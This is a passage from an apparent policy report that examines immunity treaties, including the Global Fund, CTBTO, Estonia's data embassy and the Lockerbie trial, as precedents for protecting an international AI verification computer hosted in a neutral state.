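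The same article protects the Fund's property and anything else it uses for its purposes, which would cover chips lent by one of the rivals. Switzerland may not requisition, confiscate or expropriate any of it, but the protection from seizure by a court is subject to the five exceptions. In theory, a court could order a server seized to satisfy a claim over a road accident. Insurance should prevent that in practice, though excluding the hardware from every exception would be simpler.

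The Fund may use codes in its official communications, which Switzerland may not censor. Its couriers and sealed bags have diplomatic protection and may carry data storage media, so a Prover could send encrypted drives this way if the centre had no network connection. The Fund can install its own wiring inside the building without the usual approval, but it must coordinate its telecommunications equipment with the Swiss regulator.

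All officials have immunity for what they say and do in their work, and keep it after they leave. The executive director and senior officials have diplomatic status. Outside experts on mission also have immunity for their official acts, and their papers and storage media are inviolable. Switzerland must make it easier for people on official business to enter, stay and leave, whatever their nationality, which would matter for American and Chinese inspectors. Guards whom the Prover sends to watch the building do not fit easily into these categories, because they serve the Prover, not the organisation, so the agreement for a verification centre would need a separate category for them.

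The Fund pays no direct taxes and no value-added tax on official purchases, and Swiss rules for international organisations govern its imports. But a host can waive only its own customs rules, so the country that makes the chips could still refuse to export them.

Article 27 is more worrying because it lets the Federal Council take "the precautions necessary for the security of Switzerland". The Council must then approach the Fund as quickly as circumstances allow, so that the two can agree on how to protect the Fund's interests. The agreement doesn't define security or list the permitted precautions, and it is unclear whether they can include entering the building. The Fund has little that Swiss security services would want, but they might want access to a computer holding a rival's most advanced models. Either rival could reasonably ask what would happen if Switzerland came to regard those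 models as a danger.

Immunity belongs to the Fund rather than to the people it protects. The executive director must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the Fund's interests. An engineer who stole model weights could therefore be brought before a Swiss court, but only if the director agreed. The Fund must also provide a remedy outside the courts, such as arbitration, for people with contract claims against it.

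If the Fund and Switzerland disagree about the agreement, either can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side picks one, and those two choose the president. If they can't agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses one. But the agreement has no remedy if one side fails to appoint its arbitrator, and no rule about which side must give way while the case continues.

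Either party can end the agreement with two years' written notice. That is plenty of time to move three racks of equipment, but perhaps not enough to find another country that both rivals accept. The agreement has no clause on electricity supply or police protection for the building.

### The 1946 Convention

Much of this wording goes back to the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946). The older text is stronger in several places:

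| | Global Fund agreement | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Switzerland | Every UN member that joins the Convention |
| Protected data | Archives, documents and data storage media | Archives and documents |
| Protected property | No requisition, confiscation or expropriation; seizure by a court only in the five exceptions | No search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation or "any other form of interference" |
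| Effect of a waiver | Can extend to enforcement | Never extends to execution |
| Imports for official use | Swiss rules for international organisations | No duties, bans or restrictions |
| Exception for the host's security | Yes | No |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators | International Court of Justice |
| How it ends | Two years' notice from either side | When the state leaves the UN, or joins a revised convention |

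The most useful wording for a verification computer is the ban on "any other form of interference", which covers executive, administrative, judicial and legislative action. A host that deliberately cut off the building's electricity would arguably be interfering with the property, even without searching or confiscating anything. The UN's property also cannot be put up for forced sale even if the UN separately and explicitly waives its immunity, which is stronger protection than ordinary practice provides.

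A new verification body could not rely on the Convention unless it belonged to the UN, but it could ask for the same wording. Switzerland's 1946 agreement with the UN, published by UN Geneva, contains almost exactly the same clause on property. A negotiator who was offered the Global Fund's narrower terms could cite that agreement to argue for the broader clause.

### Are model weights "archives"?

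Weights on a disk are the easy case, because the Global Fund's agreement covers storage media in the Fund's possession as well as media it owns. The protection would therefore apply even though the weights belong to the Prover. Under the 1946 Convention, a lawyer would have to argue that a file of several trillion bytes of numbers is a document. That argument is plausible, but the Convention's drafters did not have such files in mind.

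It is less clear whether working memory is protected. During a check, the weights sit in the memory of the AI chips, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Intermediate results stay there for only a fraction of a second. The organisation would argue that a memory chip stores data and is therefore a data storage medium. The host could reply that the Global Fund's agreement also lists data storage media among the things a courier may carry, which suggests the term means disks and tapes, not parts of a running machine. The text does not settle the question, but the broader reading seems better, because the clause would have little point if officials could read the same information from the memory instead of the disk.

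The answer matters less while the computer is in an inviolable building, because the host may not enter or take the hardware. It becomes important if a body's archives are protected but its premises are not, or if the host copies data without entering, for instance by picking up radio signals from the chips. Inviolability ought to rule out secret copying as well as seizure, but neither text states this explicitly.

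In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier's staff run the inner room, so the host could also claim that the data are in the Verifier's possession and that the organisation's immunity does not cover them. The host agreement could address these problems with a definition that names weights, test questions, encryption keys and the contents of memory, whoever owns or controls them.

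### CERN and its two hosts

Most of the bodies in Geneva need little more than offices, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, needs heavy equipment and a lot of electricity. It dates from 1954 and has 25 member states, according to the Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva. Its site lies on both sides of the Swiss-French border. The Swiss headquarters agreement applies only on the Swiss side, so CERN has a separate agreement with France.

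Three racks of computers can sit in one country, unlike an accelerator many kilometres long, which may have to cross a border. Splitting a verification cluster between two hosts would give each government access to part of the hardware, and tampering with either part could spoil the result. Two complete clusters in different countries would be safer, since one could continue if something happened to the other.

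Switzerland's agreement with CERN is dated 11 June 1955 but took effect retroactively from 3 May. Its June 2009 agreement with Gavi, the vaccine alliance, likewise took effect from January of that year. Backdating can cancel a tax bill but can't undo a search that has already happened, so a verification centre would need its immunities in force before the first chip arrived.

To buy land for the centre, an organisation must also apply to the foreign ministry under the Host State Act, and the ministry consults the canton (the regional authority). Approval depends on building permits and safety clearance, and the plot may be no larger than the organisation's official work requires. A reluctant host could cause long delays here without violating anybody's immunity. The Act also allows a willing host to provide interest-free building loans over 50 years, free equipment or premises, and extra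 police protection.

### The data centre in Vienna

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the closest existing equivalent to a verification computer in a neutral state. More than 300 monitoring facilities around the world send measurements to its headquarters in Vienna. Computers and analysts there search the measurements for possible nuclear explosions, as described in CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

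Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, or sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear. The software first picks out unusual signals at each station, then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. It issues a first list of events within an hour, and fuller lists after four and six hours as more data arrive. Analysts correct the results and publish a reviewed bulletin within two days.

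These signals can reveal an explosion but can't reliably show that it was nuclear. To find out, other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which may take days or weeks to arrive on the wind. If a station finds something suspicious, analysts use weather data to trace the air back to where it might have come from.

Every state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the right to all the raw data and analysis from its monitoring network. More than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres are connected to the network, and a state's own experts can examine the measurements. The CTBTO tells member states where and when an event happened and how strong it was, and they decide whether it was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test will also be able to request an on-site inspection.

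The treaty is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The CTBTO nevertheless has a working data centre with more than two decades of records. It operates through a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. Rivals negotiating over AI could likewise start building and testing a neutral data centre before they had finished ratifying the treaty it would serve. The centre would still need funding, which legal immunity does not provide. The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) that funding problems were threatening the CTBTO's monitoring.

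### What Austria guarantees

Austria and the Preparatory Commission signed their seat agreement on 18 March 1997. The *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* grants the usual immunities and follows the UN rule that no waiver of immunity extends to execution. It also covers the running of a technical facility much more fully than the Global Fund's agreement does.

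The Commission may get computers from any source, and install and replace them as it needs. It may move equipment in and out of Austria without restrictions. It can set up its own communications links instead of using the Austrian network. It may encrypt its messages, and Austria may not intercept them. The wording explicitly includes computer-based communications, but probably doesn't cover stray radio signals from a chip.

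Austria must ensure that the building has the electricity, water and communications requested by the Commission's head, its Executive Secretary. If a service fails or is about to fail, the authorities must treat the Commission's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. This doesn't guarantee uninterrupted power, because essential agencies might also lose power in a severe shortage, so a computer would still need its own generators. Austria must also provide police protection at the edge of the site and take reasonable care that nobody forces their way in or causes a disturbance nearby.

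Austrian law applies inside the building, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction there, except where the agreement provides otherwise. But the Commission can make regulations for its work there, and an Austrian law that conflicts with a valid regulation has no effect in the building. If Austria and the Commission disagree about whether there is a conflict, the regulation prevails until arbitrators decide. This rule would help protect a computer that must run without interruption. Under the Global Fund's agreement, by contrast, Switzerland could insist on its own interpretation throughout the case.

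The arbitration procedure is also more robust. If one side has not named its arbitrator within six months of the other side naming theirs, the President of the International Court of Justice can do so. The first two arbitrators then have three months to agree on a third, who may not be Austrian. An obstructive government can't prevent the case from being heard, but assembling the tribunal could take nine months or more. An award that late could not restore trust in chips that officials had already removed.

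The agreement applies whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the state concerned. Austria can't end it alone. It lasts until both sides agree to end it, the Commission moves its seat out of Austria, or the permanent organisation holds its first conference after the treaty enters into force. Some provisions continue after a move, so that the Commission can wind up its work and dispose of its property in an orderly way. The agreement has no general exception for Austria's security like the one in the Swiss agreements.

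Emergency access leaves a small gap in this protection. Austrian officials normally need the Executive Secretary's consent to enter, but they may presume it in a fire or a life-threatening emergency. They must leave at once if asked. This rule causes little difficulty for the Vienna data centre, but in a verification centre a few minutes of confusion might give somebody time to swap a component. The rivals would probably want automatic fire suppression and their own guards to stay with any emergency crew.

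Austria might also hesitate to offer an AI verification centre much better terms than it gave the CTBTO. If it grants another intergovernmental organisation more favourable conditions on a similar matter, it must extend them to the CTBTO. Extending a general improvement in immunity would be a bigger concession than extending a clause about AI chips, which the CTBTO may never need.

### Shared data and secret data

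The Vienna centre has a major advantage over the proposed AI cluster because its members share the data. A host that broke in would gain little, since other governments can already have the same measurements. Falsifying the results would also be difficult, because the network's digital signatures show whether anyone has altered the data in transit, and a state that doubts the CTBTO's analysis can do its own.

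The larger cluster can't share its data as the Vienna centre does, because AI weights must stay secret and the Prover would not allow a hundred national data centres to keep copies of its model. Outsiders would have to rely on the cluster's verdict without seeing the evidence, whereas the Vienna centre avoids giving verdicts. The host would therefore have on its territory both model weights that are extremely valuable to steal and a body that might accuse a great power of cheating. Austria's record with the CTBTO is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a host would keep the same promises under that much temptation and pressure.

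The quantities of data also differ. The Vienna network carries a little over 30 gigabytes a day on average, so one 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would equal about 400 days of its traffic.

Part of an AI verification system could still follow the Vienna model. A centre could collect commitments from every monitored facility and send copies to all the member states without revealing secrets. With those copies in place, nobody could change the record unnoticed, even by seizing the centre. The small referee could also work fairly openly. Only the larger cluster's contents would need to be kept secret from everyone, including the host.

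## What does Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg show?

Since 2018, Luxembourg has hosted a server room that holds copies of Estonian government data and that Luxembourg's police may not enter. A treaty gives the room immunities modelled on those of an embassy, so people call it a data embassy. It is a useful precedent because it addresses how to keep a computer's contents secret from the host country, a problem that the nuclear-test data centre in Vienna mostly avoids.

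### Why Estonia wanted copies abroad

Estonia has no paper records of its laws or land registry, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, so a failure of its computers could stop the state from working. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* says that a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Talmazan's *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy* (2019) reports that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonians also began to ask what would happen to the state's data in a war.

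*Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that Estonian diplomats once carried hard drives of critical data to embassies abroad. In 2014 the government piloted Microsoft's public cloud and found it technically feasible to back up and run selected services there. But a copy in a commercial cloud remains subject to the courts and warrants of the country where it is stored, and Estonia wanted sole jurisdiction over its records.

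The project with Luxembourg began in 2015, and the two governments signed a treaty on 20 June 2017. Talmazan reports that the first four core databases, including the land and business registries, moved in early June 2019, and that six more were due by September. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up "data embassy" in Luxembourg* lists the treasury, pensions and identity-document databases among the ten. Estonia was paying Luxembourg €200,000 to €300,000 a year, which would be a trivial sum for a verification centre. The time needed is more worrying, because two friendly governments took about two years after signing the treaty to move the first core databases, and rivals would probably take longer.

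The servers hold copies that Estonia keeps updating. e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital services, says the servers can also run the most critical services if the systems at home fail.

### The agreement, article by article

The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* has only ten articles. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, published them with the government's comments in *Projet de loi 7185* (2017) and approved the treaty by 58 votes to 2. Under the first two articles, Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in full working condition, and Estonia owns the equipment inside it.

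Article 3 makes the space inviolable and exempts it from search, requisition, attachment and execution. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's "authorised representative". The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. Unlike Austria's agreement with the CTBTO, it does not require officials to leave at once if asked. The room might also be unstaffed, in which case nobody would be there to ask them to leave.

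The ban on entry covers people who exercise public authority. It does not obviously cover a technician employed by the company that runs the building, although the government, in its comments, describes the article as keeping out everyone Estonia has not authorised. A verification centre would need the broader rule written into its treaty.

Under Article 4, Luxembourg must protect the space against intrusion and damage. Its measures count as appropriate if they match the protection it gives itself. This is easier to check than a vague duty to take reasonable care, but it doesn't require Luxembourg to do more, and a small state's usual security may not stop a great power that wants an AI model. According to the government's comments, the building will also meet NATO's standards for physical security, which would reassure Estonia but do little to reassure China.

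Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity from "every form of legal process", with none of the five exceptions in the Global Fund's agreement with Switzerland. However, the immunity covers only what Estonia installed, not the building's generators and cooling plant, which belong to somebody else. The servers cannot run for long without them.

Under Article 6, all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room count as its archives and are inviolable. Estonia may use any code or encryption in its official communications and send material by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the room's communications, or compromise their confidentiality. If events beyond either side's control interrupt communications, the room gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. The agreement has no similar promise about electricity, beyond the general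 duty to provide working premises.

Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. Luxembourg can't go in to check, so it has to rely on what Estonia says the servers do. The agreement's purpose is limited to hosting Estonian data and information systems, and would need rewriting to cover a computer that re-runs somebody else's AI training.

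Article 8 applies international and EU law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. Disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side has two months to appoint one, and those two choose a president from a third country. If any of the three has not been appointed three months after the request, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. This should be faster than the equivalent procedure in Austria's agreement with the CTBTO.

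Under Article 10, either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This clause looks designed for an occupied country with a government in exile, or with two rival governments. It doesn't specify how to decide who legally represents Estonia, so in practice Luxembourg would choose.

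The agreement gives no immunities to people. A room of backup servers does not need them, but a verification centre would have resident operators and guards, whom the host could arrest or expel.

Luxembourg remains sovereign over the data embassy's room but has promised not to use certain powers there. The treaty transfers no territory, although officials in both countries have described the room as Estonian territory. A host agreement for a verification computer could also achieve no more than a promise of this kind.

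### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

Much of this wording comes from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that governs embassies. The preamble says that the agreement is in the spirit of the Convention, but that the Convention is "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. The government's comments go further, stating that the data centre is not an embassy and that the Convention does not apply to it.

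A data embassy does not fit easily within the Convention's definition of an embassy's premises, which covers buildings, or parts of buildings, "used for the purposes of the mission". Diplomats represent their country and negotiate for it. Jovan Kurbalija argues in Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* that a protected data vault does neither, and so is not an embassy in the traditional sense.

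Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), lawyers for the International Committee of the Red Cross, are more open to the idea. Their paper, *Inviolability in the digital era*, considers the similar rules that protect international organisations. The usual definition of premises includes rented parts of buildings and sets no limit on their number, so they think a separate set of dedicated servers could arguably qualify. Data merely passing through a commercial provider's shared machines would not make those machines premises. They acknowledge that nobody has explicitly endorsed the view that a data centre can count as premises.

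The case for treating the data as archives is stronger. The Convention makes a mission's archives inviolable wherever they are, and CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law* applies this to electronic as well as paper correspondence. Raab-Gray and Marelli quote the legal scholar Eileen Denza, who argues that the rule can protect confidentiality only if it covers computer storage outside the host country. They also cite the case about the American hostages in Tehran, in which the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach while militants held the embassy's documents, so archives evidently stay protected after someone takes them.

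The scholars Buchan and Tsagourias, however, draw on a British Supreme Court judgment to argue that data stop being an organisation's archives once the organisation passes them on and gives up control. Even the broadest rule about archives mainly protects information, so officials could still enter the room where it is kept.

Estonia chose not to rely on these arguments. Laura Kask, then chief legal officer in the office of the government's chief information officer, told Microsoft that Estonia did not want to be the first to go to court to find out whether the Convention applied. That was surely right, and two rivals would have even less reason to rely on an untested interpretation.

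### The building on avenue Foch

A state might try to avoid the problem by putting the computer in a building and declaring the building part of its embassy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered an attempt to give a building embassy status in *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020).

In late September and early October 2011, French investigators seized luxury cars at 42 avenue Foch in Paris. They were investigating how Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had paid for the building and for luxury goods. On 4 October, Equatorial Guinea's embassy told France that it had been using the building for its diplomatic mission for years, and paper signs identifying the building as embassy premises appeared there the same day. France rejected the claim a week later and kept rejecting it as Equatorial Guinea described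 the building first as a diplomat's residence and later as the embassy's offices. A French judge ordered the building attached in July 2012.

The ICJ conceded that the Convention's wording was of little help in deciding how a building becomes diplomatic premises, so it relied on the rest of the treaty. Diplomatic relations depend on mutual consent. A host can declare a diplomat unwelcome, but it has no similar way to reject a building. If a foreign state could choose any building it liked, an unwilling host would have to either protect the building or break off relations. Even after a break, the host would still have to respect and protect the premises. The Court also noted that Germany, Brazil, South Africa and others require prior approval for embassy buildings, apparently without objection.

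The Court concluded that a building does not become diplomatic premises if the host state objects in good time and its objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. France's objection met these conditions, so 42 avenue Foch had never had diplomatic status. *Equatorial Guinea v France*, a critical case review, accuses the Court of creating law "out of thin air". The complaint is partly fair, since the three conditions do not appear together in the Convention, but the judgment is the best guide to how a court would rule in a similar case.

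A great power therefore needs the host's agreement to create a protected verification site in Geneva or Singapore. It can't just rent a building and declare it protected. The judgment offers some protection to a state that has that agreement, because a host that accepted a site and objected years later would have trouble showing that its objection was timely. But the Court left this to the circumstances of each case, so a treaty that names the building is safer.

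Equatorial Guinea asked for interim protection on 29 September 2016, and ten weeks later the Court ordered France to treat the building as inviolable until the case ended. The final judgment came four and a half years after Equatorial Guinea filed the case. The Court had jurisdiction under an optional protocol to the Convention, which Estonia probably could not use for a data embassy outside the Convention. Estonia would have to use the arbitrators in Article 8 of its agreement with Luxembourg, which does not mention interim orders.

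### Later data embassies

Monaco followed Estonia and signed its own treaty with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021 because it is too small to keep two storage sites far enough apart. It covers about two square kilometres, and the Luxembourg government cites a recommended distance of 120 kilometres between sites. Luxembourg now hosts a duplicate of Monaco's government cloud at Bissen.

The Red Cross committee's agreement is more useful to anyone drafting terms for a verification computer. The committee set up a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg in 2022, under an agreement signed that June and in force from September 2023. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that it borrows definitions from the Estonian text and then widens them:

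| | Estonia, 2017 | Red Cross committee, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Stored on the equipment | Stored or processed, including data that others hold for the committee |
| Whose data | Estonia's | Any that the committee owns, uses or holds |
| Equipment | Owned by Estonia | Owned or rented, including network devices and cabling |
| Remote interference | Not mentioned | Luxembourg may not interfere "by cyber means" |
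| Data in transit | Confidential and free from censorship | Inviolable, with an explicit ban on interception |
| Staff | No immunities | Immunity for official acts |

The word "processed" matters most for AI because it would cover weights in a chip's working memory during a check. It is unclear whether the Global Fund's agreement covers them. The ban on remote interference deals with a host that copies data without entering the building. Raab-Gray and Marelli read the ban as ruling out surveillance as well as altering or disrupting data.

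Like a referee, the committee holds confidential information from parties who are fighting each other, and each needs to know that the host cannot read it. But those parties do not share control of the servers. The committee uses them for its own work and is solely responsible for them.

Bahrain passed a domestic law, Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 on cloud services for foreign parties, instead of negotiating a treaty with each guest. Such a law is quicker to use, but the host can repeal it on its own, so it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

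Other schemes were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* surveyed them. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would make it a host for other countries' data. India was exploring a data embassy in the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore was considering one in GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat, India. In early 2023, India had also offered to host data embassies, but Law School Policy Review (2024) found it unclear whether the government meant to accept the legal consequences of calling a building an embassy.

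The war in the Gulf has made the idea more popular, but it has also shown that immunity from search does not protect a building from drones. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centres in the region, and airports and a stock market stopped working. Another objection, made in Internet Policy Review, is that many of these projects depend on foreign technology. The Saudi plans involve Nvidia, Google and Oracle, and even Estonia's government cloud had help from Dell and Ericsson. A country that trusts its suppliers may be able to accept this dependence, but two rivals could not.

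### One owner or two?

Luxembourg's record since 2018 offers limited reassurance, because it has had so little reason to misbehave. Both countries belong to the EU and NATO. Estonia's data would be of limited use to Luxembourg, and hosting them supports its ambition to become a trusted centre for the world's data. A similar ambition could help protect a verification computer, since a host whose business depends on trust would lose a lot by allowing unauthorised access, but it would have to outweigh much stronger temptations than Luxembourg has faced with Estonia's data.

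The data embassy also holds backups. If officials broke in, Estonia could compare the copies with the originals at home, replace the servers and carry on. Estonia can also keep a backup encrypted until it is needed, with the keys in Tallinn. But a cluster that re-runs AI training has to decrypt the weights to work, and comparing files afterwards would not show whether anyone had altered its chips.

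A verification computer would also give governments more reason to interfere than Estonia's backups do. Outside a war or a cyberattack, nobody has much interest in what happens in Estonia's server room on a particular day. A verification computer would sometimes detect cheating by one of the two powers behind it. That power would badly want the result delayed or discredited, and it would have guards in the building and a right to be consulted about who enters.

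Nearly every safeguard in the Estonian agreement depends on one person, the authorised representative, who approves entry and receives the equipment at the end. With two rivals, a rule that either could approve entry would let one of them invite the host's police in. A rule that both must approve would prevent this, but it would also let one of them keep out an engineer whom the other urgently needed. The articles therefore carry over unevenly:

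| Article | Carries over? | What assumes a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| 3, inviolable premises | Yes, except for consent | One representative approves entry |
| 4, protection | Partly | Both sides must accept the host's security standards, and NATO's would not do |
| 5, immunity of equipment | Yes, if it covers borrowed and jointly owned machines | Only Estonia's assets qualify |
| 6, archives and encryption | Yes, preferably in the Red Cross version | The archives belong to the state that stores them |
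| 7, limits on use | Partly | Nobody inside has a motive to accuse the centre of misuse |
| 8, arbitration | The procedure does | Only the host and the one owner can bring a case |
| 10, notice and custody | The notice period might | Everything goes back to one state |

Custody is the hardest of these to adapt. If the agreement between the rivals collapsed, the host would hold one side's models and the other side's tests on machines that both might claim, so an instruction to return everything to the lawful owner would be little help.

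Giving each side its own room would keep more of the Estonian model. Each of the three clusters in Cankaya's design could be a small data embassy with one owner and one authorised representative, under three nearly identical treaties with the host. Each owner would still have to keep the other side's secrets, so the guards and limits on outgoing data would remain necessary. The treaties would also not cover the equipment that connects the rooms, which would have no single owner. An official could tamper with that equipment and spoil the verdict without entering any of the protected rooms.

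## What do the Lockerbie trial at Camp Zeist and the Iran–US tribunal show?

A verification computer would have to serve two rivals, unlike Estonia's data embassy. States have already tried this with two courts in the Netherlands. In 1999 a Scottish court moved to a former air base there to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. Since 1981 a tribunal in The Hague has decided claims between Iran and the United States, which have had no diplomatic relations throughout that time. Only the location was neutral in the Lockerbie case, while Iran and the United States also share control over choosing their tribunal's judges.

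### Seven years of argument about a place

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In November 1991, Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah. Libya had no extradition treaty with Britain or the United States and refused to hand the men over, though it offered to try them itself. *Trial of Lockerbie Suspects Before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands* (1998) describes a stalemate in which neither country would give Libya the evidence it needed for a trial. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992, cutting Libya's air links and arms supplies, and tightened the sanctions in 1993.

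In January 1994 Robert Black, a law professor at Edinburgh, suggested holding the Lockerbie trial in a neutral country under Scottish procedure, with an international panel of judges instead of a jury. Libya accepted, but Britain and the United States did not. Later that year Nelson Mandela offered South Africa as a venue, and the British prime minister, John Major, turned the offer down. In 1997 Mandela warned that no country should be complainant, prosecutor and judge at once. Inter Press Service reported that in the spring of 1998 the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, was still rejecting a trial in the Netherlands.

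By then the sanctions were losing support. In June 1998 African governments resolved to stop observing them from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a neutral venue. The International Court of Justice had also ruled that it could hear Libya's case against the two countries. On 24 August they offered a Scottish trial in the Netherlands, which The Independent called a U-turn, but with Scottish judges instead of Black's international panel.

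The offer came with the draft Dutch treaty and the necessary British legislation attached. Three days later the Security Council adopted resolution 1192 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give states binding orders. *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case* required Libya to send the two men and to make evidence and witnesses available. It also required the Netherlands to detain the men when they arrived, and invited the UN Secretary-General to nominate observers for the trial.

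The resolution's most useful feature was probably that it suspended the sanctions automatically once the Secretary-General reported that the men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied French investigators about the bombing of another airliner, UTA 772. The Council did not need to vote again, so no permanent member could block the suspension after Libya had complied.

Mail & Guardian's *UN suspends sanctions, Gadaffi vacillates* (1998) reported that Libya's ambassador had told the Council his country accepted a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Libya took another seven months to hand over the two men, while it sought assurances and Mandela, Saudi Arabia and UN officials mediated. The men flew to the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the suspension of sanctions took effect.

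Libya was a fairly weak state under sanctions that both sides had reasons to end. The United States and China could each veto any UN Security Council resolution pressuring them into a similar arrangement for AI, so both would have to want it.

### A Scottish court on Dutch soil

The arrangement needed a change in British law and a treaty with the Dutch. The *High Court of Justiciary (Proceedings in the Netherlands) (United Nations) Order* (1998) allowed Scotland's supreme criminal court to sit in the Netherlands. The two governments signed the treaty on 18 September 1998, less than four weeks after the offer. The Dutch provided Camp Zeist, a disused American air base near Utrecht. Three Scottish High Court judges sat without a jury, but otherwise the trial followed ordinary Scottish rules.

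Tractatenblad's *Agreement concerning a Scottish trial in the Netherlands* (1998), published in the Dutch treaty series, gives the court much the same protection as an international organisation gets from a headquarters agreement. The premises and archives are inviolable, and the court's property is immune from "any other form of interference", a phrase taken from the UN's 1946 Convention. The territory remained Dutch. The two states divided their powers there as follows:

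| Matter | Scottish court or British government | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the site | Scots law governs the trial, and the court can make its own regulations | Dutch law applies to everything else, unless it conflicts with those regulations |
| Entry | The court's registrar decides | Officials need the registrar's consent |
| Security | The court controls the inside and may have armed staff | Police guard the outside, and come in if the registrar asks |
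| Prisoners | The court holds the accused and can briefly detain witnesses or people in contempt | Dutch authorities may not prosecute the accused for anything they did before arriving |
| Staff immunity | The British ambassador can waive it | The government has no power to lift it |
| Utilities | The registrar requests what the court needs | The authorities supply it, with the priority that essential government agencies get |
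| Money | Britain pays all costs | The justice ministry estimates its costs each quarter and accounts for them |

Several of these terms would suit a verification centre. The registrar had to give the Dutch the name of everyone carrying a gun on the site and the gun's type, calibre and serial number. A host that accepted armed foreign guards on those terms could perhaps accept American and Chinese guards around a computer. The protection of the court's archives also covers materials that others made available to it, which would help with model weights that a Prover had only lent. The rule on emergencies is tighter than those in the Austrian and Luxembourg agreements, because Dutch officials could presume consent to enter only if they couldn't reach the registrar or a designated deputy in time.

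The limits on moving the prisoners mattered more to Libya. Under Article 16, Britain could take the two men from Camp Zeist to the United Kingdom only to serve a sentence or to face a jury trial that they had requested in writing and confirmed to the court in person. Britain and the United States also promised not to seek their transfer anywhere else during the trial, and to let them go home if the court acquitted them. A host agreement could similarly restrict the removal of model weights by listing the few circumstances in which they may leave the building.

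Other terms depended on trust between allies. Article 26 left the Netherlands free to take "such measures as it may consider necessary" to protect its national security. This clause is wider than its Swiss equivalent, because the Dutch government alone would judge what was necessary and did not have to consult anyone afterwards. Article 28 left all disputes to negotiation between the two governments, without arbitrators. If Dutch police had entered on security grounds, Britain could only have complained, and the treaty gave Libya, which was not a party, no right to complain.

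The United States was not a party either. Klip (1999), in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands*, found it unclear why, since the Americans had made the offer jointly with Britain. He also pointed out that the outcome would not bind them. A verification agreement that left out one of the rivals, or an important ally of either, would likewise not bind the state it left out.

### One trial, one year at a time

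The Netherlands agreed to host only this trial. The treaty ran for one year, could be extended by mutual agreement, and would end automatically on the day after the trial and any appeals finished. Because the initial term was only one year, Dutch law did not require parliament's approval for that period.

The treaty entered into force on 8 January 1999, and its first year was due to end before the trial opened. On 16 December 1999, about three weeks before the deadline, the two governments extended it by exchanging notes (Tractatenblad, 1999). Nobody seems to have doubted that the Dutch would agree, but if they had refused, the court would have lost its legal basis while it was holding two prisoners. A host under pressure from a great power might be tempted to let a short agreement lapse, since that would break no promise. An agreement to host a computer that has to run for years should therefore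 renew automatically unless a party gives long notice.

The arrangement ended as planned. The judges dismissed Megrahi's appeal on 14 March 2002, and the treaty terminated on 15 March, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website.

Hosting the Lockerbie trial for three years cost tens of millions of pounds. Britain had to deposit the Dutch justice ministry's estimated costs before each quarter began. Paying in advance gave the host little reason to complain about money. It also meant the country whose prosecutors brought the case funded the whole court, which is normal for a criminal trial. But if one rival funded a verification centre alone, the other could easily use that to dispute any result it disliked.

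### The verdicts

The trial opened on 3 May 2000 and lasted 36 weeks. The prosecution said that Megrahi and Fhimah had put a suitcase containing the bomb on a flight from Malta, and that it had travelled through Frankfurt to London. Investigators traced clothes from the suitcase to a shop in Malta, whose owner, Tony Gauci, said that Megrahi resembled the man who had bought them. They also found a fragment of circuit board matching timers that a Swiss firm had supplied to Libya.

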